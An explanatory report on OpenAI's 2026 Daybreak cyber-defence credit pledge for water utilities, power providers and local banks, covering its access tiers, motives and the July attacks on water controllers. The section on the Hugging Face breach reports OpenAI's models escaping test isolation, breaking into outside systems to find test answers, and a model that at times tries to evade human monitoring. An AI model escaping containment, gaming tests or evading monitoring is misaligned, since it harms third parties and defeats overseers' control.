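# Why OpenAI's September 2026 Daybreak pledge targets water utilities, power providers and local banks

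## What OpenAI pledged on 3 September 2026

OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders programme subsidizes the use of the company's cyber-defence models by organizations that run essential services but have small security budgets. OpenAI put the programme's value at $1 billion. Greg Brockman, the company's president, announced it on 3 September 2026 to 300 security leaders at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) also reports that the company unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its most capable model yet, on the same day.

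OpenAI's announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), commits the billion to subsidized access to models and products, training, technical support, and partnerships. The list of recipients starts with water and wastewater systems and electric grid operators, followed by state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software, and anyone else with limited security resources. Many of the water systems, electricity providers and banks are small and have few or no security staff.

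OpenAI wants recipients to use up the subsidy within six months, by early March 2027. The announcement gives no closing date for applications and no rule for credits left after that.

The $1 billion is a global commitment that starts in the United States and later extends to partner countries. "Daybreak for America" is OpenAI's name for all its work on protecting American services, including a training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives state and local bodies threat warnings and incident help. OpenAI gave no separate figure for Daybreak for America, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1 billion will stay in the country. The announcement also includes the Daybreak Defense Network, a set of more than 35 products and services that other security companies build on OpenAI's models. These are for enterprises, though a small operator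 might encounter one through a security firm it already pays.

OpenAI is also not entirely consistent about what the $1 billion covers. At the top of the announcement, it covers access, training and technical support, but further down it covers only subsidized access. The banner on the programme's main page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, offers "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". No published breakdown resolves this. The split between credits and human help may matter more than the total to a water system with nobody on staff who could run the software.

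### The work, and the machines it concerns

OpenAI lists the jobs it has in mind: reviewing old code, looking into suspicious activity, finding and validating vulnerabilities, ranking them by risk, and writing and testing patches. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is the software change that removes it. Validating a vulnerability means showing that the suspected flaw is real and exploitable, which spares a small team from chasing false alarms.

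OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a Daybreak model to find a bug in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. When the browser converted certain values to whole numbers, it skipped a safety check and could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number to look up an item in a list, it could reach past the end of the list into memory used for something else, which an attacker could read or overwrite. The researchers confirmed the bug and reported it to Google, which fixed it.

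A browser is part of information technology (IT), the computers that handle email, billing, payroll and customer records. A bank's systems are nearly all IT, but a water or power utility also has operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run this equipment directly. A PLC might start a pump when the level in a tank drops below a set point. An intruder in a utility's IT can steal or lock records, while one in its OT can change what the pumps do.

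OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive production systems. A utility that followed this advice would presumably let the model examine a copy of a controller's program or settings without giving it access to the live controller.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

An attacker could make most of the requests that a defender makes of an AI model, so OpenAI's public models screen security questions and refuse many of them. Daybreak, which OpenAI launched earlier in 2026, relaxes those refusals for people and organizations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the company's mainline models with fewer refusals for common defensive work such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds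 models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity, for approved organizations that carry out authorized break-in tests or build working exploits to prove that a flaw exists. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

Red allows far more offensive work than Blue. OpenAI built an internal test from requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol, a mainline model, completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model in Red, completed 95.0%. The test left out the routine work Blue is meant for, so Blue may still be useful to a small operator. But an operator who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous by building the attack will generally need Red, or an outside firm that has it.

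Blue also doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. According to OpenAI's help page, updated in November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Blue users can open Astra and the later GPT-6.2 models, but with the same safeguards as any other customer; only Red loosens them. OpenAI describes the pledge as putting frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, into the hands of frontline defenders. Most of those defenders will use Blue, which offers reduced refusals only on models about a generation behind. OpenAI is working on extending the version of Astra with looser safeguards to Blue.

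When it made the pledge, OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. One organization may hold several workspaces, which are shared accounts, so the number of separate organizations could be lower. The users OpenAI named were cybersecurity companies, defence organizations and law enforcement agencies, which all employ specialists, unlike the groups the billion is meant to reach.

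### How an operator applies

An operator needs OpenAI to approve both the subsidy and access to the models. To seek the subsidy, it fills in OpenAI's web form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, describing what it protects and how credits would help it find and fix vulnerabilities. The form is an expression of interest, and OpenAI states on it that a submission does not guarantee eligibility, money or a timetable. Applicants also indicate whether they need access, funding or both, according to *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, an article in The DropTimes, a trade site for users of the Drupal web software. The article adds that OpenAI has published no detailed criteria for judging independent open-source projects.

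Before granting access, OpenAI reviews the organization's identity, its security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the account it expects to use. Approval is not automatic, and a purchase or contract does not guarantee it. OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That criterion seems to favour a security company over a town of 3,000 people, although OpenAI may well apply it differently to the groups in the pledge.

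After approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects. In some tools, the user must then switch it on for each request. Individuals can also apply, but only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and at least one physical security key, a small device used to confirm who is signing in.

An approved organization may use Daybreak only on systems that it owns or operates, or that it has explicit permission to test. A bank that relies on an outside supplier to host its accounts, for example, would need that supplier's consent before using Daybreak on the supplier's systems. Organizations also may not lend or resell their access. Firms that want to build the models into services for customers go through a separate partner programme.

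### What a billion dollars in credits amounts to

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can spend it on having a model read code or search network activity records, but not on a new programmable logic controller, another company's firewall or an employee. Axios noted at the launch that many of these organizations also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems.

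The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which are public systems that supply the same population all year. If OpenAI divided the whole $1 billion evenly among them, leaving nothing for electricity providers, banks, governments or other countries, each would receive about $20,000. Over six months, that is about $3,300 a month for model use at prices OpenAI sets, and none of it could be spent on salaries. OpenAI has not announced an even split, however. Most water systems will probably never apply, and those that do could receive far more or far less.

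Recipients would together have to use about $5.5 million of credit a day to get through $1 billion between 3 September and 3 March. A small town's water department has a limited amount of code and probably nobody with the time to run it through a model, so that pace would require a great many participants or some very heavy users. The cost to OpenAI is the expense of running its models, which may be well below the price it charges, and the company has not said how it values the subsidy.

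"Subsidized" may not mean free, either, and the announcement gives no subsidy rate. If OpenAI covered half the price, a water system would have to spend $20,000 of its own to receive its illustrative $20,000. OpenAI did give free credits in an earlier, much smaller offer, worth up to $1 million, to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems, but it has not promised them to everyone under the new programme.

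### What followed

A week after the pledge, OpenAI made a second offer, this time with a stated discount. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US federal government's purchasing agency, whose terms OpenAI extended to state, local and tribal governments. The agreement cuts the licence fee from $15 per user per month to zero and halves the usage charge. Every verified government body gets approval for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. Red remains available on request at full price. The terms run from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028.

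A small operator's access and price depend largely on who owns it. A town's water department should count as part of a local government, and so should get into Blue without the case-by-case review that other applicants face. A privately owned water company or a community bank can't get in this way. The discount also lasts 27 months, against six for the credits, so a town that starts on credits this winter would know its price afterwards, which is half of OpenAI's commercial rate, paid from its own budget. It is unclear from the announcement whether the two offers combine. If credits can be spent at the discounted rate, they buy a public utility twice as much use as a private one.

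On 23 September OpenAI said it would also offer Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to defend civilian infrastructure, working with the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report relayed by Stan (2026) in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*. Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, Dmytro Kushneruk, expected to use the tools to sort through logs, respond to incidents, inventory systems and check code.

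OpenAI's support for Ukraine probably comes out of the $1 billion it had already pledged, because OpenAI had called that sum global and had said that partner countries would follow within weeks. The reporting leaves some doubt. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reported that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies meter use) to support the Ukrainian initiative, which could mean a separate pledge. If there is only one pledge, American operators share it with a national government at war, whose cyber-incident team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

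By early December 2026, halfway through the six months, OpenAI does not appear to have published the value of credits awarded or used, or the number of water systems, electricity providers or banks that had joined. On 1 November it was still inviting organizations to register their interest. OpenAI did report on 17 November, in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. But NATO has its own agency for communications and information systems, so its usage is a poor guide to how much a rural utility will use.

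The programme's main page lists results only for open-source software, where OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support. The models and human experts raised 1,885 possible issues across 65 projects and produced 661 patches, 458 of which the maintainers accepted.

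## Why OpenAI chose these recipients

OpenAI has not published how it chose the recipients or which groups it considered and left out. In the announcement, it said these defenders have great responsibility and few resources. Its president gave another reason in August, that attackers would soon have similar tools. Outside observers and the order of events suggest three more: a presidential order in June, an embarrassing breach in July, and the company's interest in finding customers. OpenAI could have acted for all five reasons.

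OpenAI already had this kind of recipient in mind by the spring, before any of that summer's events, which partly explains its choice. In February 2026 it committed $10 million in credits for cyber defence, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. Protect.Computer's *OpenAI Expands GPT-5.4 Cyber Defense Program* describes the intended users as under-resourced defenders, including nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure. On 29 April OpenAI followed with a plan for "democratizing" AI-powered defence, which VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* summarizes as getting advanced tools to trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. The September pledge was a hundred times larger than the February commitment and much more specific about recipients.

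### Need

OpenAI says it is "starting where the gap is greatest", which implies that a dollar of model use does the most good there. A large technology company already pays people to hunt for flaws in its systems, so a model adds only a little. At a water system with no security staff, probably nobody has looked, and the first search should find the most. Residents also can't switch to another supplier while the system recovers from an attack. And small operators may be losing an old protection, which was that skilled intruders didn't think a town of 3,000 people was worth their time. Once software does most of the intruder's work, a small target takes little effort to attack.

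Axios reported that critical-infrastructure organizations have long lacked the budget, manpower and time to improve their defences. At the launch event, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described weeks of conversations with companies' heads of security. He thought the median response was that outages of critical infrastructure might become "just a way of life", with a city losing its water for a week. The Register, a technology news site, reported the remark in an article that Autobound (2026) excerpts.

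OpenAI's list of priorities matches need fairly well, but it oddly omits hospitals. The Register's article names hospitals, water systems and electrical utilities as attractive targets for ransomware, in which criminals lock up an organization's computers and demand payment. The announcement mentions "health systems" further down, and a hospital could presumably apply as one of the "other organizations with limited security resources". The list also includes open-source maintainers, who don't run an essential service but whose code is used in many other organizations' products, so fixing one flaw can protect thousands of users.

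The recipients' needs are a weaker match for the kind of help OpenAI is offering. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* argues that these organizations lack people more than tools, and that a rural water authority with a better scanner would still have "the same two engineers". Tatyana Bolton, who leads cybersecurity work at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, praised OpenAI for including operational technology as well as IT. But she told The Register that credits alone would not solve the problems there, which include old equipment, too few engineers and a strong reluctance to accept automated changes or rapid patches. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that access is useful only to defenders with enough training and support. It plans to provide some of both through the pilot with MS-ISAC, but has not said how much of the $1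 billion will go to human help.

OpenAI has also been consulting utilities about what they need. In the week of the pledge, it held a second gathering, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve more than half of the US population. It would take more than 50,000 small utilities, at 3,000 customers each, to serve that many people, so large utilities must serve most of them. Large utilities have their own security departments. If they and regional banks also turn out to have used most of the credits, that would be strong evidence against need as the main explanation. OpenAI has released no figures on the size of the organizations it has helped.

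### "The Defender's Window" and the open letter

Small operators have been short of money and staff for decades, so their need can't explain why OpenAI acted in September. For that the best document is an essay from August by Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, on his personal blog. It followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. His argument has five steps:

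1. AI models can increasingly automate parts of real attacks. That makes old weaknesses, such as a bug deep in a program or a permission everyone has forgotten, easier to find and exploit.
2. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI tried to give defenders an advantage by releasing its cyber capabilities only to people it trusted.
3. That advantage won't last. Other companies have since released open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities "only a few months behind the frontier".
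4. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find and fix their weaknesses. Over time this may favour them, because models could learn to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that software is secure.
5. Defenders should therefore fix as much as they can in the coming months, before attackers have tools as good as theirs.

Brockman expected the next capable open-weight model at the end of August. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identified it, from a link in the essay, as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Zhipu. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July breach, also predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities OpenAI's agents had shown. OpenAI's safeguards don't cover those models. A developer can refuse a suspicious request on its own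 servers, but it has no such control over a copy that somebody runs at home.

Brockman gives a small example of the fourth step. He asked an OpenAI product to examine his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including settings that let anyone forge email from his address. It then fixed them in about an hour. But the website doesn't run an essential service, and Brockman could approve every change immediately. Finding flaws is often faster than fixing them. The Next Web reported that a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic found 10,000 critical flaws within a month and that patching fell behind. A utility that can update its pump controllers only during planned maintenance might find most of its flaws inside the window but not fix them until after it has closed.

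The third step also overlooks how open-weight models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried an American model, but the model's safeguards made it useless for the job. Hugging Face then defended itself with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Fortune). The episode supports giving defenders models that refuse less, which is the purpose of Daybreak. It also suggests that a capable open-weight release strengthens defenders as well as attackers, so the window may not close as sharply as Brockman fears.

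The essay never mentions water utilities, power companies or community banks. Its ten recommendations are for organizations that write software and have a security team. It recommends that they all hold "hack weeks" and start using AI agents to review code. An open letter on 27 August connected the window for preparation with essential services. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported that nearly 130 organizations initially backed the letter, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, with OpenAI leading the effort. By the following week, more than 150 backed it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the backers warned organizations they had only months to prepare.

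The signatories of OpenAI's letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, say critical infrastructure security teams have historically been under-resourced. They ask every organization to treat defence as urgently as a live incident. They want security companies to make AI tools usable for infrastructure operators and help install them, and governments to pay for defence, beginning with essential services that lack staff or money. They ask AI companies to contribute model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. For equipment that can't be patched without interrupting a service, they recommend compensating controls, which protect the flawed machine in some other way, such as cutting it off from the internet.

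OpenAI met its own request to AI companies seven days later. It had almost certainly been preparing the pledge when it circulated the letter, so the letter is fairly good evidence of how the company wanted people to understand the pledge, but little evidence that outside pressure prompted it. The other signatories committed to much less. TechInformed noted that the letter contains no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money, and that some signatories were using it to point to products they already sold.

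If defenders have the better tools for only a few months, a credit that a utility uses in 2028 would help it much less than one it uses this winter. That would explain the six-month target. The explanation would look weaker if open-weight models fell further behind, or if OpenAI took months to approve the operators it says are in a race.

### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes a list that looks much like OpenAI's. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks. One purpose was to "facilitate access" to security tools for state and local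 authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, the tools could include "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency sets with classified tests.

The order, the letter and the pledge name overlapping groups:

| Group | Executive order, 2 June | Open letter, 27 August | OpenAI's pledge, 3 September |
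|---|---|---|---|
| Water systems | Under "local utilities" | Named | Named first |
| Electricity providers | Under "local utilities" | Not named | Named |
| Community banks | Named | Not named | Named, with regional banks |
| Hospitals | Rural hospitals | Named | Not among the priorities; "health systems" mentioned later |
| State and local government | Named | Local governments | Named |
| Open-source maintainers | Not named | Named as partners to share tools with | Named |
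| Nonprofits | Not named | Not named | Named |

The inclusion of local banks most strongly suggests that OpenAI drew on Trump's order. The order singled out community banks as needing help, and OpenAI did the same three months later. The letter did not, although its signatories included major banks. But bankers had also been lobbying for access to advanced models, and OpenAI may have been responding to them. OpenAI also left out hospitals, the first example in the order, which a company copying the list would be unlikely to do. And anyone listing small organizations that people depend on would name much the same ones.

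OpenAI had reasons to want the administration's goodwill. Forlini reports that the government effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June over security concerns, and that OpenAI had to work "very closely" with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. Brockman had given $25 million in January to a political fund aligned with Trump. The order provided no new money for small operators. Trump made it subject to available appropriations, and the only grant funding he told officials to look for was for applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. A company that gave away such tools at its own expense would be doing the administration a favour. But that motive is an inference. The order does not require OpenAI to give anything away, and the company's announcement does not mention the order. The $10 million in credits also came well before the order,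 and before the draft that leaked on 22 May, which Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes as nearly identical to the final text.

The agencies' own progress is hard to measure. On 10 June IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that CISA was starting work on AI-enabled defence tools, directives to federal agencies and government-wide access to frontier models, and that there was concern that staff cuts and lost expertise would limit what it could deliver. Cybersecurity Dive called the order a major test for the diminished agency, though CISA insisted it was ready. The 30-day deadline for the directives passed on 2 July, as did the deadline for a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Yet on 27 August the letter's signatories were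 still asking governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI, which suggests that little had reached these organisations by then. No agency seems to have published a count of the hospitals, banks or utilities that have obtained a model through the order.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. TechInformed, citing an independent investigation, reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, and by 24 July Fortune (2026) was reporting that AI executives wanted the company to release more details.

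The argument that reputation was a motive rests mostly on timing. OpenAI published its full report on the breach on 26 August, the open letter on 27 August and the pledge on 3 September, the same day it unveiled Astra. Earlier that week the company had said Astra reached the "critical" level of cyber capability on its own risk scale, and The Straits Times reported OpenAI's admission that the model at times tries to evade human monitoring. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position had good reason to want publicity for protecting drinking water, and small-town utilities make more sympathetic recipients than Wall Street banks.

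OpenAI had already used the breach to promote its services. In its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) encouraged other defenders to apply for trusted access to its models. Forlini noted the sales pitch and reported that some industry watchers wondered whether the company had staged the incident, though there was no evidence that it had. The breach clearly influenced OpenAI's thinking. Brockman opens his essay with it, calls it a "watershed moment" for cybersecurity, and admits that the company had underestimated its models' real-world abilities. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) also cited the breach, along with the summer's attacks on American water systems, as background to the pledge. But the timing would be the same whether OpenAI made the pledge to promote its services or decided to fund defence because the breach had taught it that attackers would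 soon be dangerous.

A more generous reading of the shared launch date is also possible, that if a new model makes attacks easier, its developer should help defenders as soon as it releases the model. The access rules weaken this reading somewhat, because most small operators will use Daybreak Blue, which leaves Astra's ordinary safeguards in place.

OpenAI's earlier offers suggest that concern for its reputation wasn't the origin of the idea, but it could still explain the size of the pledge. The company went from $10 million in February to $1 billion in September. The order, the breach, the attacks on water systems and the release of several strong open-weight models all came between those dates, so timing alone can't show which of them led to the increase. A budget or planning document from before July would answer much of the question, but none is public so far.

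### Credits, customers and dependence

The pledge is good for OpenAI's business, whatever the motive. Recipients can spend the credits only on OpenAI's products, and the six-month target encourages them to build the models into their routines quickly. Through its partner programme, OpenAI invites security firms to combine its models with their own products and "customer relationships", which brings in buyers that OpenAI would otherwise have to find itself. Brockman presented the pledge to an audience that Axios had expected to be enterprise security leaders, including security chiefs from Fortune 100 companies. Viewers could register for that day's keynote, "The Defender's Window", through a form on OpenAI's *Intelligence at Work* page. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for its share sale, and that in August it was telling investors about a 32% rise in business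 customers.

Small operators are not very promising customers, though. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, an analysis the market research firm published when Daybreak launched, lists the standard GPT-5.5 model at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Forrester thought one thorough scan of a large company's code could use millions of tokens. A scan that used five million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $55, and a water system that ran one every week would pay about $2,900 a year. If all 50,000 community water systems in the United States did the same, OpenAI would take in about $143 million a year, a small return on $1 billion in credits. Round-the-clock monitoring would cost more, but a company looking only for revenue would have started with bigger organizations, which Forrester expected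 to spend between $250,000 and more than $2 million on Daybreak for each major body of code.

The commercial motive therefore explains the form of the pledge better than the choice of recipients. It explains why OpenAI offered credits instead of cash and announced help for rural utilities alongside more than 35 products for enterprises. The case for a commercial motive would be stronger if OpenAI directed most of the credits to regional banks and large utilities, which could become substantial customers, and weaker if recipients could spend the credits on another company's models.

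Critics worry more about what happens to the recipients afterwards. The Next Web noted that the subsidy installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. An operator that reorganizes its security around those models by March will then have to pay for ongoing work, since new flaws keep appearing. If it can't pay, it loses the tool and perhaps the only person who had learned to use it. Futurism quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", and people buy it on a meter. It also relayed the complaint that AI companies hook customers with low prices and then raise them. A utility that relied on one model could also lose access through a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the government, which left Anthropic's customers without Fable for most of June.

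Brockman had partly answered this before the pledge, writing in his essay that OpenAI had plenty of competitors worth evaluating and that what mattered was "less the specific tool" than getting capable AI to defenders quickly. The open letter similarly recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. This argument has some merit, because a flaw stays patched whichever model found it. Six months of free use could therefore do lasting good even if the utility then stopped using the tool.

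But a utility can't act on Brockman's advice with credits that work only at OpenAI. Forrester advised large companies to keep their existing security tools and avoid committing to one AI supplier. Its example was Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which built its own testing system so that it could switch models. Mozilla has engineers who can do that, but a water department with no security staff would depend on an outside firm, which may be selling a product built on OpenAI's models.

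## Water: the July 2026 attacks on small-town systems

On the morning of 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's treatment plant wasn't working. Braham has about 1,700 residents and lies 70 miles north of Minneapolis. Attackers had shut down the plant's computerized controls from outside, which stopped the well and the plant and left the town with only the water already in its tower, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026).

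Residents still had water because gravity fed their taps from the water tower, but that supply would last only until the tower ran dry. The town asked them to avoid non-essential use. Its staff cut off outside access to the computer system, took manual control of the pump and restored the flow. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts the outage at nearly two hours. It dates the attack to 13 July, but other accounts place it on the 27th. The attackers did not change the chemical doses. Kevin Stahl, Braham's city administrator, told Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, that a person has to be physically in the plant to do that.

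A stopped pump looks much the same whether the cause is a hacker or a worn part. Braham's officials learned that other towns had similar outages when they contacted Minnesota's IT teams, McLaughlin (2026) reported for NPR in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran*. The state eventually counted more than 30 affected water systems.

State officials kept most of the affected towns' names private, and only four were public by 29 July. Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, lost communications with two water towers and several lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. South St. Paul had to run part of its system by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to speed its response. Minnesota IT Services, the state agency helping the towns, said it counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, even if water service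 was unaffected. Braham, where both the well and the plant stopped, was therefore probably among the worst of the 30 cases.

Braham still held its annual Pie Day soon after the attack, but its water plant was still disconnected from the internet on 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). This made extra work for the town. Its public works department has two people, and someone had to be in the building for every change to the treatment because staff could no longer make adjustments remotely.

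### From seven states to twelve

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, published the first official national count on 30 July in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July. Some had lost water pressure, and some had flooding. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

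Utilities issue boil-water notices when pipes lose pressure because untreated groundwater can then seep in through cracks and joints. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and officials issued a short-lived boil-water notice. Two New Jersey utilities temporarily could not monitor or manage their equipment remotely, but staff switched to manual operation without interrupting the supply, according to Katersky (2026), in *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems on 1 August, and an official told Casey (2026) that all nine were operating safely.

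By 5 August the number of states had risen to at least twelve, according to unnamed sources who spoke to ABC News and CBS, in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Officials gave the same number five days later in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). This is consistent with the FBI's earlier count of seven, which was a minimum on 30 July based on reports from the first few days. Twelve was the minimum a week later, after more utilities had checked their equipment. Some publications kept using the older number because it was the official one. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) still referred to seven states on 7 August, as did McLaughlin on 12 August.

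In guidance dated 21 August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity in July against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water and wastewater sector. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) treats these as 100 utilities, and CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, treats them as 100 municipalities. CISA's wording supports neither reading, since one utility can own several exposed systems. The agency also counted all the systems it saw targeted, including any where the attackers achieved nothing. Even 100 separate utilities would be 0.2% of the country's 50,000 community water systems.

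According to SecureWorld, CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That fits with its earlier mention of boil-water notices only if "significant" means widespread or lasting. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, a security company that specializes in industrial equipment, was more alarmed. He told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many targets at once "with operational impact", and that he knew of victims outside the water sector. On 6 August, WaterISAC, the water industry's organization for sharing warnings about threats, described the activity as still expanding in *Ongoing Threat Activity Targeting PLCs* (2026).

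### The evidence for Iran

As of late August 2026, the US government had not formally blamed anyone. Most people who had examined the attacks suspected Iran, with which the United States had been at war since 28 February.

Federal agencies had been warning about Iranian hackers for months. On 7 April, EPA (2026) and its partner agencies announced an advisory about attacks on the controllers used by water systems and other infrastructure. They updated it on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks began, under the title *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). But the two federal notices issued about the new attacks on 30 July do not name a culprit.

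The first document to connect the two was a WaterISAC memo that Greenberg (2026) obtained for WIRED and reported in *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran*. The memo said that the Minnesota Fusion Center, where the state shares intelligence, had found the attacks "aligned" with the campaign in the April advisory. This is a fairly weak claim, because it means that the methods matched, and they were simple enough, and by then public enough, for someone else to copy. Katersky reported that officials were considering whether another country had imitated Iran to influence American decisions about the war.

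The intelligence agencies were privately confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible, two people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer carried on 10 August. The agencies had not formally blamed the Guard, partly because they still disagreed about which group within it had carried out the attacks. One of the two people added that officials might also be reluctant to contradict President Donald Trump, who had blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" government and said that Iran had bigger problems. Tim Walz, the state's Democratic governor, blamed Iran and said that Trump knew Iran was responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

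Private researchers also disagreed about the group. Joe Slowik, who tracks foreign hackers, named the Guard's Cyber Electronic Command in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 31 July. The security company Tenable thought the pattern was consistent with CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Guard that had attacked a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023. Another company, Claroty, had evidence pointing to a different Iranian group, Handala. CSIS's commentary says that CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, but McLaughlin had reported on 12 August that neither the Iranian government nor any well-known group had done so. The claim may have come later, but it would be weak evidence of who was responsible because, as CSIS points out, Iranian groups publicize and exaggerate attacks to frighten people.

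Iran therefore seems the most likely culprit, but the strongest evidence is classified, and the public knows of it only through anonymous officials. On 27 August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still called the attribution uncertain.

The attackers, whoever they were, do not seem to have singled out Braham. Its mayor, Nate George, thought they had been looking for "the internet access points and the vulnerable technology". CSIS's commentary also describes the campaign as opportunistic. Braham was already worth an attacker's time, although one argument for OpenAI's pledge is that AI will soon make small targets worthwhile. Neither federal notice of 30 July mentions AI, but on 19 August NSA (2026) warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at controllers made by another company, Siemens.

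### How the controllers came to be open

A water system's equipment is often spread over several miles, with a well at one end of town and a tower at the other. Attaching a cellular modem to the PLC at each site lets an operator check the tank level or start a pump from home. The safe way to do this is through a gateway that checks who is connecting and blocks everyone else. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, many of the controllers that attackers reached in July had no gateway or firewall. They were directly on the public internet, where anyone who scanned for them could find them.

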